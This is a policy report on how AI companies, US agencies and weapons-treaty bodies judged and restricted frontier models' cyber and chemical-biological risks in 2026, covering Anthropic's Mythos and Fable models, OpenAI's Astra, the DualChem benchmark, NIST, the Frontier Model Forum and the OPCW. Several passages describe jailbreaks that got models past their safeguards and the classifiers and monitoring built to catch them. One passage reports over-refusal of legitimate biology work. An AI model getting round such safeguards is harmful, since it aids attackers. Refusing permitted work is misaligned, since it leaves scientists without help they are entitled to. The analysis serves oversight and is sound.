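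AISI found that month that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, which was independent evidence for the restriction. It is harder to tell from outside whether the safeguards had improved enough by June or whether Anthropic had become more willing to take the risk. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. It also says the US government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat them. None had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help. These efforts were substantial, but Anthropic itself decided they were enough.

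Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of the danger from its cyber capabilities, although no threshold required it to. Earlier versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's main safety policy, had listed cyber operations only as a capability under assessment, and the version that took effect in February no longer mentioned them.

### The government withdraws Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, it received a government letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those it employed. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it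 shut off both models for everyone.

The government has said little about its reasons. Its letter gave no details of the national security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that officials feared people could get around the models' guardrails. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let the company give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", writing that talks had "yielded significant progress". About 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*.

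Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to proactively look for and address security risks, DW reported. He said publicly that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune.

Anthropic's much more detailed account traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a vulnerability. When Anthropic gave the same problems to other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave an attacker almost no added capability.

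Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier. The company says it blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. These promises may have mattered more to officials than the classifier did, since a classifier for one technique does little to stop techniques nobody has found yet.

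The published evidence favors Anthropic, but Anthropic supplied nearly all of it. The government may have had classified information, or it may have treated a small bypass as a sign that worse ones existed. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI stopped publishing its assessments that same month, so outsiders can't compare its findings with Anthropic's description.

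The legal basis is uncertain too. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that the directive most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department regularly sends these notices, called "is-informed" letters, to companies that export chips and chip-making equipment to China. It had never used one so broadly, against every foreign national anywhere in the world.

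If Just Security is right about the statute, the government used a power meant for weapons of mass destruction to respond to a bypass that, as far as is publicly known, concerned ordinary software flaws. There may be a good legal justification, but no one can judge it unless the government publishes the order or its reasoning. Some observers suspected that officials had singled out Anthropic, because the Defense Department had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February.

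The order also came ten days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which disclaims any mandatory licensing of new models. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Rebecca Hersman (2026) called the episode a "pickup game" in which government and industry made up the rules as they went along. Anthropic doesn't dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wants a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

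Such a process would include an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure.

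### OpenAI's path from "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

On 7 August OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

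Without waiting for certainty, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model with software tools. Staff are expected to stop the activity behind a top-priority alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the cost of the computing it covers. The two-week halt in training was mainly a response to the Hugging Face attack, in which Astra played no part.

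OpenAI's evidence, published on 1 September, was fairly direct. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks, but some of those vulnerabilities might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 newer vulnerabilities. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke through the protections of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

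Those are two targets, while the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, so OpenAI still had to use judgement, and it erred on the side of caution.

Two days later, on 3 September, OpenAI began to release Astra. OpenAI's framework allows the release of a model rated Critical if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI decided that Astra's did. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But determined attackers try more than once, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who made ten would succeed at least once about 59 per cent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also uses classifiers and account monitoring, which could catch someone who keeps trying.

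### Anthropic's two biological thresholds

Anthropic uses the label CB-1 for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Its higher threshold, CB-2, covers help with new weapons whose consequences could be at least as bad as those of COVID-19. In July 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and in September it found the same for Claude Opus 5.5.

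Models may soon reach the higher threshold. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

These findings rest heavily on expert opinion. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on the later Mythos 5.1, found that Anthropic's case depended mostly on red-teaming, in which the model had failed to show good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had not introduced a new automated test for CB-2 since May.

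Anthropic had also rewritten the CB-2 threshold on 26 May, two weeks before it released Mythos 5. It said the new wording would better match the threat it was worried about. That is a legitimate reason, but Anthropic didn't explain in its list of changes whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold. A company that revises a threshold shortly before a close decision should publish whether the model crosses it under both versions.

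If a model reaches CB-2, Anthropic promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) to extend protections at least as strong as the existing ones to more types of use, and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. It also recommends a higher standard for the whole industry, under which even well-resourced groups would be unlikely to jailbreak a model or steal its weights, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard unilaterally. Crossing the threshold would therefore not automatically delay a release.

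### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Earlier versions of the policy were stricter. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also cited the ambiguous test results, a political climate hostile to regulation, and the difficulty of meeting the highest standards alone. One example it gave was a RAND security standard for stopping the most capable state hackers, which RAND calls "currently not possible".

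In the illustrative calculation, if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, one company's delay might prevent only 10 per cent of the harm instead of 80. A delay costing 200 units would then not be worthwhile even if the model were certain to be dangerous. If all the developers delayed together, the delay would again be worthwhile when the probability of danger was above 25 per cent. The reasoning that supports dropping a unilateral pledge therefore also supports binding rules.

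Sofi (2026) argues in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering to Them* that voluntary arrangements will not survive competition without outside oversight. He quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who didn't think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its word.

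The old pledge was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point to a clause that would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protections. They also say that when reaching a threshold could force a costly pause, a company has a reason to deny that its model has reached it. They were critical at first but came to think that openness about the limits was better than a promise nobody would keep. They still worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

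Anthropic kept the protections it already had and wrote that the competitive situation it feared had not yet arisen. The change is therefore good evidence that competition weakens promises about future models, but not that Anthropic released a model it would previously have held back.

Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model if it has a clear lead, or if its competitors have strong protections that it can't yet match. But its policy defines "highly capable" by whether a model can automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, so the ability to help design a new biological weapon would not by itself trigger either promise. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, which leaves the decision to its leaders at the time.

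Events since February suggest that companies will still accept short delays. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. OpenAI held back Astra and reported "great cost and delays" to its research from the tighter security. Within weeks or a few months, each company had safeguards it considered adequate. No company has yet faced a danger that would take years to control while its competitors kept releasing models.

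### Who decided, how fast and on what evidence?

| Case | Who decided | How fast | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent rated High in biology, July 2025 | OpenAI | At release, a month after it announced preparations | No proof that the model had crossed the threshold |
| Mythos Preview restricted, April 2026 | Anthropic | Before any public release | Company results and AISI's tests |
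| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 withdrawn, June 2026 | US Commerce Department | 3 days after release; controls lifted after 18 more | None from the government; a detailed reply from Anthropic |
| Astra rated Critical, September 2026 | OpenAI | 25 days after the first warning | Test results and expert assessments, from the company |
| Opus 5.5 placed below CB-2, September 2026 | Anthropic | At release | Company tests and expert judgement |

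The Commerce Department's order was the most drastic response and had the least published evidence behind it. The department acted faster than a normal regulatory process would have allowed, which a government may sometimes need to do. But because the order was unexplained, other developers couldn't learn from it what to fix in their own models. In the other four cases, the developer judged its own product. Mythos Preview was the only case in which a government body published results that outsiders could compare with the company's.

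OpenAI could settle its doubts about Astra in less than a month because a model can demonstrate a cyberattack on a test system without hurting anyone. Nobody can safely confirm that a model has crossed a biological threshold by having its users build a weapon, and laboratory studies with harmless substitutes are too slow to keep up with new models. A precautionary rating in biology may therefore last for years without anyone confirming or disproving it. If the rating is a false alarm, it will still restrict some scientists' legitimate work for as long as it lasts.

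## How do government, academia and industry agree on standards?

Government, academia and industry agree on standards mostly through voluntary projects in which each contributes something the others lack. Government specialists know which steps in making a weapon have stopped people before, scientists can write and check test questions, and companies have the models. These projects usually produce tests, draft guidance or private agreements that no developer has to follow.

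Turning a concern into a shared practice takes six steps:

1. Weapons specialists describe who might misuse a model and where it would help them.
2. Scientists write test questions about those points, and other scientists review them.
3. Testers run the questions on many models.
4. Experts rate how serious each question would be in the wrong hands and compare the ratings with what the models did.
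5. A government body or industry group writes guidance that any developer can apply.
6. The same people revise the test and the guidance as models improve.

Many concerns are still at an early stage in the standards process. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief published in July by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that an AI agent using biological design tools might have abilities that testing the agent and the tools separately would miss. The brief identifies preliminary areas of concern, and a shared test would still have to be developed.

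### DualChem

DualChem, a chemistry test released in October 2026, has reached the fourth step. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, developed it with CAISSI, the American testing centre, under a joint research agreement announced in February 2025. Scale asked the government which national security subject to start with, and the government chose chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. DualChem, the partnership's first test, came out 20 months after the agreement was announced. By then, developers had replaced most of the models that were current at the time of the announcement.

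Experts compiled DualChem's 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. The questions are realistic and could have a good or a bad purpose, whereas Scale says earlier tests concentrated on openly harmful requests. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, gave the example of synthesizing a protein, where the same process could produce a useful material or a harmful one. Scale keeps the questions private.

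Scale ran the test on about 30 frontier models. They generally answered about 50 per cent of the 600 questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 per cent, or roughly 400. These scores are hard to judge because FedScoop gives neither the question format nor a score for human chemists. If each question had four options, guessing alone would score 25 per cent, and a model could reach 50 per cent while guessing on about two-thirds of the questions. If the models had to write their own answers, 50 per cent would be much more impressive. Sehwag said the team also wanted to know how much uplift a novice could get, but accuracy alone can't show that.

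The models often recognised a question as dual-use and answered it anyway. This isn't necessarily a failure, since most people who ask such questions have legitimate reasons. More worryingly, the models didn't weigh risk against benefit. The researchers expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, and less often in the opposite case, but Sehwag said, "we actually don't see this dependency". Training models simply to refuse more often wouldn't fix this.

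Biologists already complain that models refuse too many requests. *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, a blog post by the biology software company LatchBio, quotes a bioengineer who said of using frontier models in May 2026, "my daily experience is one of frustration". LatchBio's customers would benefit from fewer refusals, and biology filters may work differently from chemistry filters. Still, models could be answering too many risky questions and also refusing too many harmless ones.

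All the DualChem results come from Scale, and no paper describing the full method seems to be public. Scale published a paper on its biology study with novices, by Zhang and colleagues, and could publish DualChem's methods in the same way while keeping the questions secret. Scale also has a possible conflict of interest, because Meta, which develops frontier models, bought a 49 per cent stake in it in 2025. There is no sign that the stake affected the test, but it is another reason to let outsiders check the results.

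### Do experts agree on what is dangerous?

Scale found "significant" differences between the models' judgements and the experts' ratings of how serious a question was. Such a comparison is useful only if the experts agree with each other, and simple percentages overstate that agreement.

Suppose two chemists each read 100 questions and mark 20 as severe. They choose the same 10, so they agree on those and on 70 others that neither marked, or 80 per cent in all. But two people who each marked 20 questions at random would agree 68 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

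κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two chemists agreed on only 10 of the 30 questions that at least one of them called severe, so a filter trained on one chemist's ratings would often contradict the other's. FedScoop does not report a figure for how well DualChem's experts agreed.

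Experts also disagree about which misuse matters most. For a 2025 Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) report, Boulanin and colleagues asked invited experts from government, academia, civil society and industry to rate their concern about misuse of AI from 0 to 5. They also asked whether generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, had introduced new threats. The averages in the table are calculated from the published counts.

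| Misuse of AI for | Gave the top score of 5 | Average concern | Said generative AI was "game-changing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political purposes, such as deception and surveillance | 14 of 15 | 4.9 | 8 of 15 |
| Cyberattacks | 9 of 15 | 4.4 | 9 of 14 |
| Physical attacks | 1 of 14 | 3.7 | 3 of 11 |

The experts also put political misuse first when choosing what should most concern the international community, with 10 votes, against 6 for cyberattacks and 5 for physical attacks. That vote was close, since three people switching from political misuse to physical attacks would have reversed their order. The ratings in the table are further apart, but about 15 invited guests can't represent experts in general. The dialogues took place between 2022 and 2025, before the models of 2026. "Physical attacks" is also a broad category, and one expert may have been thinking of drones and another of pathogens.

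In the discussion afterwards, AI experts tended to stress what was new about the technology, while specialists in a particular threat compared it with earlier technologies and asked about attackers' intentions, skills and money. This difference explains some of the disagreement. Biosecurity experts, for example, point out that past state programmes found biological weapons neither easy nor cheap to make. A severity rating should therefore come from both groups, and each expert should record which step towards a weapon the answer would make easier. Boulanin and colleagues found broad agreement that misuse needs an immediate response, so work on tests doesn't have to wait for agreement on severity.

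### Guidance and the NIST consortium

The British government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, published shortly before the Bletchley summit in 2023, was an early attempt to collect good practice. It described measures such as red-teaming, sharing information and setting thresholds in advance. Many of these later became common in companies' safety frameworks.

In the United States, NIST published its first draft guidance on the misuse of general-purpose models in July 2024, under President Biden's Executive Order 14110. NIST says more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society sent comments, and it then added an appendix on ways to test models. The second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also has appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse. President Trump has since revoked the order, and no final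 version of the guidance seems to have appeared. Developers can still follow the draft, but an auditor would have trouble treating an unfinished voluntary document as a standard.

NIST also runs a consortium that grew to about 280 companies, universities and other organisations. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, put more emphasis on innovation and adoption, and gave it six task groups. One of them, a revived group on chemical and biological security, deals directly with weapons risks, and its members are to share new approaches to measurement. No group is devoted to nuclear weapons or cyberattacks.

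Two of the other groups could help indirectly. One is preparing standard templates for documenting models and their tests, which could make system cards easier to compare. The other writes "zero drafts", early versions of testing standards that NIST submits to private standards bodies to finish.

What the consortium has achieved is hard to tell because NIST has not publicly shared records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* says that under the new agreement, members may describe their participation only in a fixed paragraph and must send opinion articles to NIST for clearance. These rules could keep a member from telling the public that a proposed standard is too weak, though some confidentiality makes sense for a group that discusses chemical and biological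 tests. Individuals can't join, so a professor can take part only if a university or another organisation signs the agreement.

NIST expected the consortium's work to resume in earnest in August 2026. NIST is also responsible for convening meetings at least twice a year on how to build evaluations, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026). It belongs to an international network of ten government bodies that has agreed on a list of key evaluation practices.

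### Revising a test

Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, can find the questions in a test that have become saturated. It estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In its simplest form:

chance of a correct answer (p) = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

information from the question = p × (1 − p)

A question that a model has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly gives 0.25 units of information about its ability. A question with a 95 per cent chance gives less than 0.05, about a fifth as much. DualChem's average score of 50 per cent therefore leaves room to measure progress, unless the average comes from a mix of questions that every model answers correctly and questions that none can.

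RAND researchers Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the method to biology tests in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*. They found that many tasks are no longer informative about current models, though some hard tasks still distinguish between them. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risks, so averaging in all the easy tasks can hide the progress that matters most.

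In October 2025 the testing centre selected Signature Science (2025), an American contractor, to develop chemical and biological tests for up to $3 million. The full amount would pay for about seven tests at METR's estimated cost for the virology test.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Companies also develop standards among themselves. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its executive director's testimony to Congress in June (Meserole, 2026). xAI is not a member, though it has an agreement with the American testing centre.

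In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum described an emerging consensus on when a model's biological abilities may call for further assessment or stronger safeguards (*Annual Report FY24 FY25*, 2025). OpenAI and Anthropic have similar thresholds for models that could help novices with known weapons. But companies that agree on a threshold can still use different tests to decide whether a model has crossed it.

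The Forum also proposed three levels of openness for the results of biological safety tests. Companies would publish some information, share some only with trusted experts and keep the rest private. The levels are meant to balance transparency against information hazards and attention hazards. An attention hazard is the risk that publicity alone will draw people to a dangerous idea.

According to *FMF Information Sharing*, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about weaknesses in their models, such as jailbreaks, and "capabilities of concern", such as abilities that could help with CBRN weapons. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting and Incident Response* adds threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models. In February 2026 the Forum reported that its members had shared such information and that the sharing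 had helped them improve safety. The exchange is confidential, so outsiders can't check how much the companies share or whether they leave out their most embarrassing findings.

### Nuclear safeguards

The people who know which questions about nuclear weapons are dangerous often can't legally explain why to the people who build the filters. Anthropic has worked on this problem since 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for American warheads. NNSA specialists tested Claude and then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that its engineers were allowed to see. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, which it tested on artificial conversations to avoid giving the government its customers' real ones.

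In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier distinguished worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96 per cent accuracy in preliminary tests, and said it was already using the classifier on Claude. Real conversations may be harder to classify than artificial ones, and most flags could be false alarms. Still, the project used secret knowledge to build a working safeguard without revealing that knowledge to the company. Anthropic said it would share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum, whose *Updates* page lists a workstream on AI and nuclear risks.

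### What blocks dialogue?

A commentary in TIME argues that companies and the institutions that advise them lack the classified intelligence to understand the threat from would-be attackers. It also warns that safeguards designed only for the worst biological attacks could miss someone who practises first with chemicals or explosives.

Security clearances solve only part of this problem. To receive classified information, a company needs cleared staff, secure rooms and approved computers. Even then, if the reason a filter should block a particular phrase is classified, a cleared employee can't share it with an uncleared engineer unless the government first prepares an explanation the engineer is allowed to see.

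Companies have their own reasons for secrecy, since their test results and customers' conversations can reveal a product's weaknesses, unpublished research or private information. Antitrust law also limits what competitors can agree on. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, the Forum's legal arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. These obstacles therefore seem manageable for technical warnings, but competitors would take on more legal risk by agreeing to delay their models than by sharing jailbreaks.

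Liability also discourages companies from being candid, because a company that reports a customer's weapons work creates a record that its model may have helped. In GZERO Media's *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat*, a department official suggested a "safe harbor" from civil or criminal proceedings for people who report a threat, even if they inadvertently created it. The official thought this might require regulation.

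University researchers can buy access to public models but depend on companies for unreleased models and versions without filters. A chemist may therefore write an excellent test but be unable to tell whether a low score reflects a lack of ability or a refusal to answer. Boulanin and colleagues recommend that major companies create safer conditions for independent evaluation.

Some companies want better contact with the government. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's red team, told lawmakers that the industry needs "good and quick and sensitive channels" for new threat information, according to Axios.

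### Hersman's AI threat fusion centre

In July 2026 Hersman, a former head of the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, proposed a permanent centre where government and companies would share classified information. The centre would prioritise chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Cyber defenders have established ways to exchange warnings, at least unclassified ones, but she argues that there is no comparable system for biological risks and that officials should build one before a crisis.

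Agencies would tell companies how real attackers work, so that developers could design better tests and classifiers. Companies would quickly report suspicious behaviour, after removing unnecessary personal details, so that analysts could connect it with other intelligence. The centre would have its own cleared staff and secure computers. Hersman wants it to complement the testing centre and the Frontier Model Forum, and to have strong protections for civil liberties.

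The proposal would help most with classified knowledge and clearances. The NNSA's work with Anthropic is evidence that specialists can turn classified information into practical warning signs, and a permanent centre could do this for several companies and more types of weapon. It would still need enough people who understand both weapons and AI, and the testing centre already has trouble matching industry salaries.

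Trade secrets and liability would be harder to deal with. Anthropic traces the government's June order against its models to Amazon's report of a weakness. Other companies may now hesitate to report weaknesses if they think officials might respond by withdrawing the model. Hersman describes trust as low after that episode. The centre would probably need rules on what officials may do with a company's report, and perhaps a legal safe harbour for reports made in good faith. That protection shouldn't cover a company that knowingly ignored a danger, or reporting would become a way to avoid responsibility.

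A classified centre could widen the gap between academics and industry, because a few companies would receive intelligence while most university researchers couldn't see it or check the safeguards built from it. Small companies might also be left out unless the centre shared unclassified warnings more widely. The effect on privacy would depend on how much customer data the centre received, since an intelligence agency could reuse weapons-monitoring records for other purposes.

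*After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American research organisation, proposes giving a similar job to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The office would coordinate AI risk information with the testing centre and other agencies. It could start sooner than a new office, and its director, Jay Clayton, already leads the Super Intelligence Force. But sharing information among agencies wouldn't by itself give companies the channel that Hersman wants. The intelligence office could collect information for the government while a separate centre exchanges it with developers.

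### Do companies write their own rules?

Companies heavily influence the standards they may later have to meet. The Forum's members worked out their biological threshold among themselves. The AI Alliance, a coalition founded by IBM and Meta that includes companies, universities and other organisations, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations in the second draft of the misuse guidance. NIST's zero drafts will also go to standards bodies led by the private sector. A company in these discussions could favour tests its models already pass, or demand precautions that only large companies can afford.

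Influence alone doesn't prove that companies have captured the process. NIST also received comments from civil society and universities, and the coalition's suggestions may have been good. Better evidence would be a standard that became weaker without a convincing technical reason after companies objected. NIST could make this easier to check by publishing the main comments beside its reasons for accepting or rejecting them.

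The usual argument for giving AI companies a large role in setting standards is that nobody else has the models, the records of how people use them or enough specialists. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) describes technical expertise as concentrated in a handful of companies, with the government trying to catch up. This is a strong reason to include companies, since a standard written without their data could require tests that don't work, but it does little to justify letting them choose the pass mark. Aircraft manufacturers also know their own products best, but regulators decide what evidence they must provide before an aircraft can carry passengers.

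RAND describes several ways to divide responsibility for AI security standards. The government could enforce standards for high-risk developers, or approve developers that want to supply federal agencies. An industry consortium could certify companies instead. Companies could also regulate themselves but work more closely with the government on standards and intelligence. American practice on weapons risks is closest to this last option, apart from the state disclosure laws.

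DualChem divides the work better than most voluntary standards. The government chose the subject and scientists reviewed the questions. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the government should analyse the results and make the policy decisions. But CAISSI has published no model assessments since June, so the public depends on Scale's summary. If CAISSI published the test's method, the experts' level of agreement and each model's score, other chemists could judge whether the test should become a standard.

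## What can weapons treaties and international bodies do?

Treaties ban chemical and biological weapons and limit who may have nuclear ones, whether or not AI helped make them. These treaties bind governments, and none gives an international body power over AI companies. Cyber weapons have no comparable treaty or inspectors. International bodies can compare evidence, run joint tests and pass on warnings, mostly when governments and companies choose to take part.

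### Three treaty regimes

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 member states. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs nuclear safeguards, the inspections and record checks used to check whether a country is diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses. The Biological Weapons Convention has only a small support unit.

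| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention | Nuclear safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What members may not do | Develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons | Develop, make or stockpile biological weapons | Make or acquire nuclear weapons, except for five recognised nuclear powers |
| Inspectors | Yes, from the OPCW | None | Yes, from the IAEA |
| Review of new science | A permanent Scientific Advisory Board, temporary expert groups and a conference about every five years | Conferences about every five years and meetings of experts | IAEA staff and advisers, and a treaty conference about every five years |
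| Power over an AI company | None directly | None directly | None directly |

The chemical and biological conventions define a weapon largely by its purpose. If someone used an AI model to design a new poison, making it as a weapon would be illegal even if it were on no official list. Compliance is harder to check, because the OPCW's routine inspections concentrate on listed chemicals and sites that governments have declared.

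Both conventions also require governments to enforce the bans at home, so a company that knowingly helped a weapons programme would normally be breaking national law, but one that released a poorly tested model probably wouldn't be. As Sofi points out, the OPCW can't make a developer submit its evaluations for outside review, disclose its red-team results or consult the organisation before a release. A government could require all three, but the Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't clearly oblige it to.

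### Why software is hard to inspect

Nuclear inspectors rely on a simple balance:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of nuclear material, receives 20 and ships 15. It should have 105 left. If inspectors measure 103, they have to find out whether the 2-kilogram difference comes from measurement error or theft.

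If a thief copies a company's only file of a model's weights, the company still has one copy, so the balance is 1 + 0 − 0 − 1 = 0. Nothing is missing, however many copies the thief makes. Destroying the original wouldn't help, and a slightly altered copy would no longer match it. An inspector who found the file also couldn't tell from it whether its owner wanted to make a vaccine or a weapon.

Chips and data centres are easier to count because they are large, expensive and hard to copy. An international inspectorate might therefore be able to check who is training new frontier models. It would have much less success tracking small biological design tools, or open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

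### The OPCW's report on AI

In March 2026 the OPCW published *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a temporary group under its Scientific Advisory Board. Board member Catharina Müller-Buschbaum chaired the group, whose 15 members came from 14 countries and were drawn from the board, universities, and the technology and chemical industries. It worked throughout 2025 and heard 26 presentations. The United States and the European Union helped fund the group and China hosted one of its three meetings, so governments that compete over AI supported its work. An OPCW (2026) presentation lists experts from Australia, South Korea, South Africa and Austria alongside the group's four subgroups.

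The group found that AI is already changing the parts of chemistry that matter most to the convention. Models can suggest ways to make a molecule and predict how toxic it will be. In one study, researchers had a commercial drug-discovery model propose tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. These were only predictions, and turning a predicted poison into a weapon would take much more work. But the group concluded that such tools can reduce the expertise someone needs to find dangerous candidates. Some companies offer tools for planning chemical synthesis with few or no checks on who is using them.

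Its more original concern is automated laboratories. A cloud laboratory carries out experiments that customers order over the internet, and in a self-driving laboratory, software also decides which experiment to run next. A customer might never buy the chemicals or touch the equipment, so authorities that watch for suspicious purchases would have "only a partial picture", in the group's words. Automated laboratories also matter to the dispute over tacit knowledge, because the novices in the Active Site trial had to do the laboratory work by hand.

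These laboratories are still most common in advanced research, so the danger lies mostly in the future. The group cites a RAND study that identified 15 organisations running cloud laboratories, few enough for the OPCW to contact them all. A cloud laboratory can also record every order, which a private workshop doesn't do. The group discusses how providers could reduce the risk by checking identities, screening requests and keeping logs.

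The group made 16 recommendations. Exactly half concern the OPCW's own inspections, staff and software, such as using AI to search the declarations that governments submit about their chemicals, with people checking the results. The others include:

- monitoring AI continuously, because the group thought no single assessment could stay sufficient
- keeping an up-to-date list of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, with special attention to tools that anyone can use unchecked
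- agreeing on signs of misuse that national authorities can look for
- pairing countries that have advanced AI skills with countries that are still building them

The recommendations are sensible but modest. The OPCW "should attempt to raise awareness" among the companies on its list, which is about as much as it can do without new powers. The group did not recommend that the OPCW test frontier models itself. It advised the organisation to hire data scientists and software engineers, so the OPCW would need time to build a testing team.

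The group recommends that the OPCW explore AI tools that map the chemicals related to known warfare agents and look for new ways of making them. The results would help inspectors prepare, but they would also be an information hazard, so the OPCW would have to guard them at least as carefully as an AI company guards its model weights.

### AI under the Biological Weapons Convention

Biology, the field that worries AI companies most, has the weakest treaty institutions. In February 2024 IAP, a global network of science academies, held a trial run of a scientific advisory body for the Biological Weapons Convention in Trieste, with AI as its subject. IAP (2024) reports that the 38 experts, from 32 countries, stressed that the convention needs a continuous review of AI trends. They informally endorsed a report of their discussions but didn't try to formulate recommendations.

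The meeting is good evidence that scientists from many countries can assess AI together in two days. But the experts didn't have to agree on what anyone should do, so it is weak evidence that governments would accept the results. In 2022, the convention's members set up a working group, which has discussed a permanent scientific body and ways to verify compliance.

In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would pioneer an AI system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, but he didn't explain how it would work. Software might pick out unusual patterns in trade records, scientific papers or satellite images. But violations are rare, so most of its alarms would probably be false, as with the classifiers that companies use on their customers. Someone would have to visit the laboratory to check whether an alarm was real, and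 the convention has no inspectors.

### Bodies that share assessments

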